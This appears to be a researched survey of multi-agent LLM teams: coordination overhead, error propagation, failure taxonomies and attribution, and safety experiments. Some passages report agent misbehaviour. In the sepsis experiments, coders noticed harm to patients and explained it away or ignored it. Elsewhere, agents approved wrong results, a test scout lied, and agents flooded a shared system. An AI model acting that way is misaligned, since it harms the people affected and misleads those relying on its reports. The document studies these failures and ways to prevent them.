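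Other figures in the paper give reason to doubt that the token budgets were matched. It reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for a single agent and 13.6 for a lead with peer links. Their success rates are almost the same, so they cannot have used the same number of tokens. The appendix also limits a single agent to 10 steps, while a lead's three workers can each take 3 steps in each of five rounds, or 45 in total. If the teams did have larger budgets, their poor average results are stronger evidence against them, and their best results may come partly from the extra computing.

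### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The table shows how much the best and worst team arrangements changed the single agent's success rate on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 50 | 34.9% | +80.8% (lead with workers) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web search) | 100 | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (independent) |
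| Workbench (office tasks) | 100 | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 20 | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (lead with workers) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 20 | 52.2% | −2.1% (lead plus peer links) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 100 | 56.8% | −39.1% (lead plus peer links) | −70.0% (independent) |

On financial analysis, a lead with workers raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Averaged over all benchmarks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, also in relative terms.

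Financial analysis gained most because it divides into independent parts, as in the merger example. Each step in crafting the diorite wall from the first section needs the result of the previous one, so the task can't be divided this way. A team adds turns for the lead to split the task and for the recipe researcher and the inventory checker to report, without shortening the crafting. If the token budget is fixed, those turns also leave the crafter fewer tokens to get the crafting right.

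### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because if a single agent solves 80% of tasks, a team can gain at most the other 20%, but it still has the full overhead and may fail tasks that one agent would have solved.

The number comes from a regression, a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms. These include the model's capability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate on the benchmark and the coordination measures. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the formula makes the effect of adding agents proportional to

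0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17, which the paper converts to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, adding agents raises the prediction, and above it, adding agents lowers the prediction.

The threshold's position is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155 (*p* = 0.487). That uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. If single-agent success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that range is nearly 20 points wide.

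The evidence for a threshold is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be correlated. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the *p*-value of the 0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the threshold their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor. But its coefficient is positive, which only shows that teams do well on the benchmarks where a single agent does well. A related term, which links the single agent's success rate to how much an arrangement spreads errors, does remain significant and supports the threshold.

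The benchmark results don't all fit the 45% threshold. Peers beat a single agent on the office tasks, even though the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the command-line tasks, a lead with workers did much worse than a single agent, which succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Single-agent success on PlanCraft is above the threshold, but the tasks are also hard to divide, so we can't tell from the losses there which of the two matters.

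### How well the formula predicts

A regression's R² is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. On configurations left out of the fitting, this formula had an R² of 0.373. A version with only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the other 16 parameters raised R² by only 0.013.

The direct coefficients for overhead (0.011, *p* = 0.611) and error amplification (0.014, *p* = 0.658) are not significantly different from zero. This doesn't show that overhead is harmless, because the study used one measured overhead figure per arrangement across all benchmarks. The regression therefore has only five distinct overhead values, and everything else that differs between the arrangements changes along with them.

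The software repair and command-line benchmarks had only 20 tasks each, so a typical success rate on either is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in both directions. Kim and colleagues nevertheless report that the threshold predicted the outcome for 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Based on their published scores, the threshold is right in 15 of the 16 cases if each model's best team counts as its result, and in 13 if the average of its four teams is used instead.

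Luck could also produce some of this pattern. GPT-5 nano repaired 1 of 20 programs alone and between 5 and 7 in teams, but if the single agent was unlucky in its one set of 20 tasks, the comparison overstates the gain. Even if teams and single agents were equally good, low single-agent scores would tend to go with gains and high ones with losses.

### Newer models and larger budgets

To test the formula, the researchers ran three newer models on the web-search benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The model that did best alone gained least from working in a team, as the threshold implies, but the test covered only three models on one benchmark.

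The formula was less accurate on the details. It had picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations in the original data, but for all three newer models it picked a lead with peer links, which was not the best for any of them. It also predicted that each model would solve 52% of the tasks alone, because its capability index gives all three the same score.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) reports a gain well above the threshold. It tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building 50 complete web apps, both as single agents and in teams where a lead could delegate to up to five workers at once. The score is the share of an app's interface tests that pass, and the figures below give the single agent's score first.

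| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Cost per app | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Only Sol's 7.3-point gain at medium effort was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005). This gain doesn't strictly refute the threshold, because the threshold concerns teams with the same budget as a single agent and this team cost 2.5 times as much. An app can also earn partial credit, so an agent that scored 77.6% may have finished a smaller share of the apps. Still, a developer who can afford a larger budget shouldn't rule out a team just because a single agent already does well.

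The developer could also spend more on the single agent. Maximum effort raised the single Sol agent's score to 89.0%, but cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. For Opus, neither more effort nor a team made a significant difference. Vals AI ran each setup only once, on one kind of software.

Most of the extra cost came from rereading cached tokens. At maximum effort, Opus's workers read a median of 224 million cached tokens per app and the lead read 17 million, while the single agent read 55 million, so the team's overhead in tokens read was roughly 340%.

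Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found a similar trade-off on tasks where an agent writes an entire program from a specification. On randomly chosen tasks, parallel workers raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1 to 5 points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. It shrank from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, as the single agent checked more of its own work.

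### What each link costs

Overhead also depends on who talks to whom. Zarov and colleagues model this by assuming that each link between two agents takes a share *c* of each agent's time. If all *n* agents talk to one another, each has *n* − 1 links and spends *c*(*n* − 1) of its time on them.

In a reporting tree of *n* agents, every agent except the one at the top has one link upwards, so there are *n* − 1 links. If each link takes a share *c* of the time of each agent it connects, the links take 2*c*(*n* − 1) in total, or an average of 2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n* per agent.

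With *c* = 0.1 and nine agents, coordination takes 80% of the team's time when every agent talks to every other, and about 18% in a tree. As the team grows, the tree's share approaches 2*c*, or 20%, while a fully connected team of eleven would have no time left to work. If tasks divided perfectly and coordination itself produced nothing, nine agents in a tree would do the work of 7.4 agents. Nine fully connected agents would do the work of 1.8, the same as a team of two.

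The average does not show how coordination is divided among the agents. A CEO with eight direct reports spends 80% of its time coordinating with them, while each specialist spends 10%. If the CEO instead has two managers, each with three specialists, the CEO spends 20% of its time on coordination and each manager spends 40%, but the team's total stays the same. In this model, a second layer is useful because it reduces the CEO's share of the coordination.

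To test the model, Zarov and colleagues measured the share of Avalon's working time spent on tool calls that involved other agents or the shared organisation. They used long software and trading tasks from the last 50 steps of training. The share rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. A CEO and one specialist have a single link, so *c* is about 0.12. The formulas then predict 21% for nine agents in a tree and 96% for nine that all talk to one another. The measured 30% is much closer to the tree's 21%, and the excess came from specialists coordinating with one another.

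The model held up on six benchmarks that were not part of training. Coordination took 28% of working time when the CEO could hire four specialists and 34% when it could hire eight. The tree formula had an R² of 0.67, while the fully connected one had a negative R², so it predicted worse than the plain average. But the measurement counts only tool calls, so it probably misses the time agents spend reasoning about messages that arrive in their context automatically.

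Some coordination is worth the time it takes, because it divides the work and catches errors. Among attempts at the same task, teams that coordinated very little or very heavily scored below average. The best-scoring small teams spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and the best-scoring large teams spent 15–20%. Teams with eight specialists coordinated more than the best-scoring large teams, though difficulty with the task may itself lead teams to send more messages.

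Coordination time doesn't account for all the lost output. If it did, the measured shares of time spent coordinating imply that a CEO and one specialist would do the work of 1.8 agents and a full team of nine the work of 6.3, or about 3.6 times as much. But eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as many lines of code as one. The ratio was about 3.9 on open-ended tasks and 1.9 on tasks with a fixed specification, where there may be less code to write. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress.

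These results make larger teams look more promising than Kim and colleagues suggest. They fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, reaching 157 turns for ten agents. They concluded that, under a fixed budget, each agent can do too little reasoning once a team exceeds three or four agents. But the curve doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of how the agents are arranged, and it extends well beyond the fitted data, which stop at four agents. When they varied team size separately, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents.

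### One agent that loads its specialities

A single agent avoids the overhead of links between agents. *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (Neubig, 2024) makes this argument, based on Neubig's experience with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Its example of a team is CodeR, which has a manager and separate agents to reproduce a bug, find the faulty code, edit it and verify the fix. The verifier can't search for the fault again to double-check its location, because only the fault-finding agent has the search tools. Summaries passed between agents also lose details, and developers have to maintain several sets of prompts or code.

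Giving one agent every tool was easy, but Neubig had no settled way to handle the specialists' instructions. Putting all their prompts into one context costs more and can distract the model. The alternative was to retrieve only the instructions a task needs, but there had been little research on this for agents.

Skills now fill that gap. OpenHands (2026) describes a skill as a file with a name, a short description, a list of trigger phrases and the full instructions. When asked to "review Python code", the agent loads the company's complete review procedure, which otherwise stays out of its context.

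Suppose a company has ten specialities, each with 3,000 tokens of instructions. One prompt that contains them all takes up 30,000 tokens at every step. If the agent instead sees ten 50-token descriptions and loads one skill, the instructions take up 3,500. A separate specialist would need only its own 3,000, but the team would also use tokens writing a brief, reading a report and running the lead agent.

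Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) recommends that many companies merge their specialists into a single agent with skills. In its comparisons across several corporate customers, this design frequently produced better results than either one huge prompt or a team of agents, and it often cost less and responded faster. One company found that the specialists in its customer-facing agent, about a dozen in all, made a consistent style hard to maintain and added delays.

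The article traces many of these teams to the company's organisation chart. Each department builds its own agent, and a lead agent then has to join them. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists further problems from the article. Departments build overlapping agents without common standards, and they add rules to a shared prompt until the rules contradict one another. Each department tests its own part, but nobody measures the overall result.

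This is a change of emphasis for Anthropic, which earlier suggested separate agents for customer records, marketing and messaging because a single agent with more than 40 tools often chose the wrong one. Even then, it recommended first trying a search tool that loads tool definitions on demand, which can cut token use by up to 85%.

The evidence for going back from a team to a single agent is thin. Cornelißen does not name the customers, and the main figure is one customer's estimate of roughly double the speed. A company that rebuilds its system may also fix bad prompts and remove unneeded steps, which would help regardless of the number of agents.

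The argument is hard to dismiss, though, for agents that specialise through prompts and notes. If everything that makes the filings worker a specialist is text, a generalist can load the same text when a filing arrives. The worker is worth keeping as a separate agent only if it provides something beyond that text.

### What a separate agent still adds

Speed is the clearest advantage of a team, because one agent can't research filings and regulators at the same time. Avalon's teams reached similar scores about three times as fast as a single agent that wrote as many tokens. In Vals AI's test, Sol's lead split each app among parallel workers within minutes and finished sooner than a single agent, but Opus's lead took up to 2.3 times as long as one agent. It usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves.

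The other main advantage of workers is that each has its own context. A single agent that loads the skills for filings, news and regulators keeps all three in its context, along with the results of every search. Anthropic therefore still recommends workers when a crowded context measurably harms results, when several tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when a single agent has conflicting instructions or struggles to choose tools.

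A single agent can also get a fresh context by periodically starting a new session with an empty conversation. In Zhang's longer runs, an agent that did this made faster early progress than one that kept its conversation, in every comparison. On hard tasks with a working reference program to copy, one added sentence telling a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent to test that program first recovered most of the team's gain at a fraction of the cost. Zhang concludes that workers help when a single agent stops checking too early, when a long session keeps editing without much improvement, or when the task benefits from more modular code, which teams tended to write.

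Separate agents can also keep information separate. Neubig accepts that teams are the right choice when one agent has access to privileged information or when agents act for different people. If the buyer and the seller in a merger shared one agent, the lowest price the seller would accept would be in the same context as the buyer's instructions. A loadable skill cannot keep the two apart, because the model can use anything in its context.

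## How errors spread through a team

An agent that reads a teammate's report can catch a mistake in it or pass the mistake on in a form that is harder to spot. Suppose the filings worker in the merger example misses the amendment and reports the old price of $2 billion instead of $1.8 billion. The shares of the company being bought are worth $1.85 billion in total, so the lead agent calculates that the investor would gain about 8% if the merger goes through. At the true price, the investor would lose about 3%.

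The error passes four points where an agent could catch it:

| Stage | What would catch the error | How it could get through |
|---|---|---|
| The filings worker writes its report | Listing the filings by date | The worker stops at the first document that gives a price |
| The lead reads the reports | Comparing the price with the news worker's | The news stories also give the old price, so the reports agree |
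| The lead writes its summary | Putting the date and document next to the price | The summary gives only the price |
| A verifier or citation agent checks the answer | Looking for a newer filing | The agreement does say $2 billion, so the citation is accurate |

Later checks have less information. Once the summary drops the date, nothing in the text suggests that the price is old, and the citation makes the price look well supported. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a pipeline of agents estimated a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

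### A simple model of surviving errors

Suppose five workers each do one part of a task, each makes an error 10% of the time, and any error that survives spoils the result. The probability that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the team fails 41% of the time. If the lead catches and corrects three-quarters of the errors, 2.5% of the parts are still wrong, and the team fails 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%, of the time. With ten workers, the team fails 65% of the time without the lead's corrections and 22% of the time with them.

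In general, with *n* workers, an error rate of *p* and a catch rate of *d*,

chance of failure = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) turns this into a theorem about error amplification, defined as the team's chance of failure divided by *p*. Amplification is at most *n* without checking and at most *n*(1 − *d*) with a lead that checks. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the errors' separate chances. In the example, amplification is 4.1 without checking (limit 5) and 1.19 with checking (limit 1.25).

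The theorem assumes that workers' errors are independent, that any surviving error spoils the result, and that the lead catches the same share of errors in every part. It also compares the team with an agent that does only one part. A single agent that did all five parts with the same 10% error rate on each would also fail 41% of the time, so the amplification of 4.1 comes from the size of the job, not from dividing it among agents.

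The model also leaves out the lead's own mistakes. If the lead spoils 5% of otherwise correct results while combining them, the failure rate rises from 12% to 16%. Real checkers also sometimes reject correct work, as the reviewers who withheld answers in Yang and colleagues' experiments probably did.

### Why amplification can be 17 or 1.2

Kim and colleagues report two measures of error amplification that give very different numbers. The per-task measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks and independent agents failed 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The other measure comes from analysing the tokens in execution traces, the logs of what the agents wrote and did. They describe it as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, but their main text gives no formula for it.

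| Arrangement | Failure rate | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent with workers | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent plus peer links | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues put the per-task ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly higher than these averages imply.

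The 17.2 can't mean that independent agents give 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already fails more than half of the tasks, and even a team that failed every one would fail only 1.87 times as often. The misreading is easy to make, particularly since the paper attributes the figure to individual mistakes cascading to the final output. Banu describes the 17.2 as a ratio of task failure rates, which Kim and colleagues' revised paper says it is not. In Banu's own theorem, that ratio can't exceed 3 for a team of three, the size Kim and colleagues used. Banu does warn against using the figure to estimate the theorem's parameters.

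It is also unclear what the trace measure captures. Independent agents scored 17 times as high as a single agent, which is hard to reconcile with their taking only 58% more turns. They have the highest score on a measure of work caused by coordination failures, even though they never communicate and Kim and colleagues record no coordination failures for them. The measure probably counts mistakes that several agents make separately and no one corrects, but the paper does not confirm this.

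The same study counts factual errors. Independent agents made 4.6% more than a single agent, while the three arrangements in which agents communicate made 22.7% fewer on average. So independent agents are 1.05, 1.18 or 17.2 times as bad as a single agent, depending on the measure. Developers who want to know whether a team will give more wrong answers need the per-task ratio, which varies widely. It was 0.57 for a lead with workers on financial analysis and 1.92 for independent agents on Minecraft crafting.

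Communication helped more with some kinds of error than others:

| Kind of error | Baseline | Independent | Peers | Lead with workers | Lead plus peer links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | not given |
| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Leaving out established facts | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | not given |
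| Misread messages or conflicting assignments | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

Teams with a lead and workers were best at avoiding omitted facts, as expected, since the lead reads every report. Kim and colleagues report a 66.8% improvement, but they measure it from the top of the baseline range, and measuring from the bottom gives 47%. A lead helped less with calculations, perhaps because it would have to redo them to find a mistake. Letting workers communicate directly introduced new errors, as agents misread one another or worked from different versions of the facts.

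Preventing workers' errors may work better than relying on the lead to catch them. Kim and colleagues paired a strong and a weak model from each of three companies on web search tasks. A weak lead with strong workers beat a strong lead with weak workers for all three companies, but only by 2 to 5 tasks out of 100.

### When agents make the same mistake

Agents that share a model and have similar contexts make correlated errors. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to build something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile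 itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents that make similar choices can also overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested access 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

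If one misleading source affects all five workers, their errors are correlated and fall on the same tasks, so the team fails on less than the 41% of tasks that the simple model predicts. But the wrong reports are also more likely to agree with one another, so the lead catches fewer of them by comparing reports. In the merger example, the news worker and the filings worker both reported $2 billion, and their agreement looked like confirmation.

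Correlated errors do the most harm when a team relies on several agents answering the same question. Suppose five agents each answer wrongly 10% of the time and the majority wins. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if half of each agent's errors come from questions that mislead every copy of the model, the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time, and adding agents can't bring this below 5%.

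Developers might try to reduce the correlation between agents' errors by mixing models, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web search. Those with a lead scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while mixed teams of peers scored 2 points higher. Almost all of the mixed teams combined a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so the experiment provides little evidence about combining equally strong models that make different mistakes.

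Specialists with different notes and tools might also be less likely than identical generalists to make the same mistakes. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test agents, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. But it did not test whether specialisation makes errors less correlated.

### Facts that don't reach the decision

A team can also go wrong when every report is accurate. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two investments, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents supported the wrong option, while the facts known only to individual agents together supported the right one.

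Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes. Groups running the other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected by chance, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because of how they exchanged and weighed information, not because the decision was too hard. Anthropic notes that human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and that members either don't mention the facts only they have or don't press them once a consensus forms.

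*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports a case in which one agent had the right view and dropped it after its peers criticised it. This is a particular risk for specialists, since each is meant to know things its teammates don't. A lead that collected every fact before deciding might avoid the problem, because it would be in the same position as a single agent with all the information, but it would still depend on the workers to include the decisive facts in their reports.

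Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, trusting a bad source. An agent had to make a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent did not know that any of them might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

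Making agents more sceptical would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. An agent that distrusts any report its teammates contradict will ignore the lying agent, but it will also ignore the only agent that has read the amended filing. Asking for the document behind each claim helps in both cases, because the lead can then judge the evidence instead of counting the agents that agree.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

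Kim and colleagues used the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, to help sort errors. Cemri and colleagues built the taxonomy by reading execution traces and identifying 14 kinds of failure. Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label traces so that they could study more of them.

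The 14 kinds of failure fall into three groups. System design problems include agents that disobey the task's instructions (11.8% of all failures). Misalignment between agents accounts for 32.3% and includes agents that drift from the task (7.4%), fail to ask about something unclear (6.8%), restart the conversation (2.2%) or ignore another agent's input (1.9%). Verification problems include stopping too early (6.2%) and approving a wrong result (9.1%). System design and verification problems together account for about two-thirds of the failures. The outdated merger price would probably count as a verification failure, although it began when a worker didn't look far enough.

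Later studies applied the taxonomy to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs and found that they differed most in how often agents approved a wrong result. With Gemini 3 Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The figures were 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. These percentages are much higher than 9.1% because they are the share of runs with this problem, while 9.1% is its share of all recorded failures.

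Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because agents have almost always approved a wrong result in a run that ends with a wrong answer. The rates for successful runs may be more informative. Agents running GPT-OSS-120B approved a wrong result in half of the runs that still succeeded, so either a later step fixed the mistake or it didn't affect the answer.

The categories do not cover every case. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes agents that settled on a midpoint to reach agreement, a behaviour that fitted none of the categories well. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models tend to fail in different ways, so the share of failures in each category measured on one model may not hold for another. When it gave three more language models the same final answers along with the correct ones, they sometimes disagreed about why a run had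 failed. The high kappa among human annotators therefore doesn't guarantee that automatic labels are reliable.

*MAESTRO* notes that many failed runs finish normally, with no error message. This happened with Xu and colleagues' agents that relied on outdated experience. A developer who looks only for crashes would miss these failures.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a failure, a developer needs to know which agent to change. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines failure attribution as finding the earliest step in a transcript whose error caused the failure. Step accuracy is the share of transcripts in which a method finds that exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which the step it picks belongs to the right agent, even if it is the wrong step.

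Suppose the merger team's transcript has 40 steps, and the filings worker, which took ten of them, made the decisive mistake at step 12. A method that picks step 15, also taken by the filings worker, has found the right agent but the wrong step. Picking a step at random would find the right agent 25% of the time and the right step 2.5% of the time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for these methods, therefore also reports a more lenient score that gives credit for a step close to the right one.

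To find which agent and which step caused a failure, researchers have had a language model read the whole transcript at once, had it go through the transcript step by step, or modelled how an error passes from one step to the next. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes the last approach with a method called EMFA. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs, EMFA identified the step more accurately than the other methods compared. It also stayed relatively accurate on steps as transcripts got longer. Other methods could be better at identifying the agent, and all the methods were much better at identifying the agent than the step.

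The data for this research are limited. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes 184 failed runs, each labelled with its decisive error, from two agent systems that both ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models fail less often and at different points, so a method's accuracy on these runs may not carry over to them.

The "earliest decisive error" can also be a matter of judgement. The lead's brief at step 2 didn't ask for the newest filing, the filings worker missed the amendment at step 12, and the lead accepted the price without a date at step 30. Correcting any one of these errors might have led to a correct answer. Because the definition selects the earliest, the decisive error could be the lead's brief, although many people would blame the worker. For a developer, the most useful step to fix may be the easiest one, for example by adding a line about dates to every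 brief.

Attributing a failure to the wrong agent also affects how agents specialise. If a system that learns from failed runs, such as EMMA, blames the wrong agent, that agent gets a note it doesn't need, and the agent that made the mistake learns nothing. A router that lowers an agent's score after a team failure can penalise the wrong agent in the same way.

### When harm is outside everyone's job

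In the simple model, each error belongs to one worker's part. But a system can also cause harm when every part meets its specification, because the problem appears only when the parts run together. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams on tasks where this can happen. In each team, a project manager split the work among eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The coders shared a workspace but couldn't message one another.

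One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test, which had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. A program within budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

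The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The difference was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each combination about 30 times.

The gap did not track a model's general capability. In another task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining views against limiting misinformation. Teams running Mythos Preview scored 3 points lower than single agents on safety, while teams running the other four models scored 12 to 17 points lower. Testing a model on one task therefore gives little idea of how a team running that model will behave on another.

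Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents fail to act because no one in particular is responsible. The term comes from research on bystanders who don't help in an emergency. A language model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it harmed patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams, even though any of a team's nine agents could have done them. When agents in a team did notice harm, they more often explained it away, left it to others or ignored it.

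The researchers then tried ways to close the gap. The table shows how much each one raised the share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team, across all five models. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain over the ordinary team (points) | Share explained by testing, finding and fixing |
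|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 | 74% |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the complete system and could change any coder's files, so one agent had both a reason to run the whole program and the authority to fix the problems it found. The manager wrote the specification before dividing the work. Coders who read it tested the whole program no more often than before, but Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. The two changes therefore complement each other, and the combination was the most reliable in both software tasks. A safety lead alone gave uneven results, and the specification alone helped only modestly.

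Group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but its average gain was not statistically significant. A chat lets a coder mention a problem without making anyone responsible for it. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help either, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

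The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news recommender, testing, finding and fixing explained part of the gap consistently only for Opus 4.7. The safety scores also depend on more than the quality of the work. The two goals conflict because a program that catches more sepsis cases also costs more, so a safety lead may change which goal the team favours without helping it build a better program.

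This finding also complicates the advice to give each worker clear limits. In the sepsis task, often no one checked the complete result because each worker stayed within its limits. A lead that divides work narrowly may therefore need to assign that check as a separate job.

Srinivasan and colleagues found a similar pattern outside software, in teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. One version was a hierarchy of twelve agents in which a partner delegated through four managers. With Opus 4.1, teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single consultant's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of delegation, with authority over the whole team, raised the score above the single consultant's. The gap was smaller on the newer models. All the experiments used Claude, so it isn't known whether the remedies work for teams using other companies' models.

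## What small prototypes can and cannot show about larger systems

Most experiments on specialised teams use a handful of agents, one or two models and a few hundred tasks at most, but their conclusions often extend to much larger systems or to hierarchies in general. Two prototypes from 2025 show which conclusions experiments of this size can support.

### A CEO with a hiring budget

In *HASHIRU* (Pai, Shah and Patel, 2025), a CEO agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash hires and fires workers under a budget. When a task needs an ability the team lacks, the CEO picks a model, preferably a small one that runs on the user's own computer, and writes a role prompt for it. Each local model incurs a charge when it is hired and another each time it is used, both based on the memory it takes up. These charges discourage the CEO from replacing workers too readily. The CEO can also write new tools and keep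 notes on past failures.

Pai and colleagues compared HASHIRU with Gemini 2.0 Flash working alone on nine sets of questions:

| Test | Questions | HASHIRU | Model alone | Worker hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 100 | 96% | 61% | one |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | 120 | 80% | 68.3% | none |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 100 | 92% | 84% | none |
| MMLU mathematics | 110 | 91.8% | 87.2% | none |
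| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 100 | 85% | 82% | none |
| ARC (school science) | 100 | 96.5% | 95% | one |
| MMLU psychology | 127 | 78.7% | 78.3% | one |
| MMLU law | 112 | 58.4% | 61.6% | one |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 40 | 5% | 2.5% | one |

The paper reports significant gains on the first four tests. In three of those, the CEO hired nobody and used only tools, which the model working alone apparently didn't have. The simplest explanation is that the tools helped with calculation, so a single agent with the same tools might have done as well. The CEO hired a worker on five tests and gained significantly on only one. On law questions, it hired a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scored slightly lower than the CEO's model did alone.

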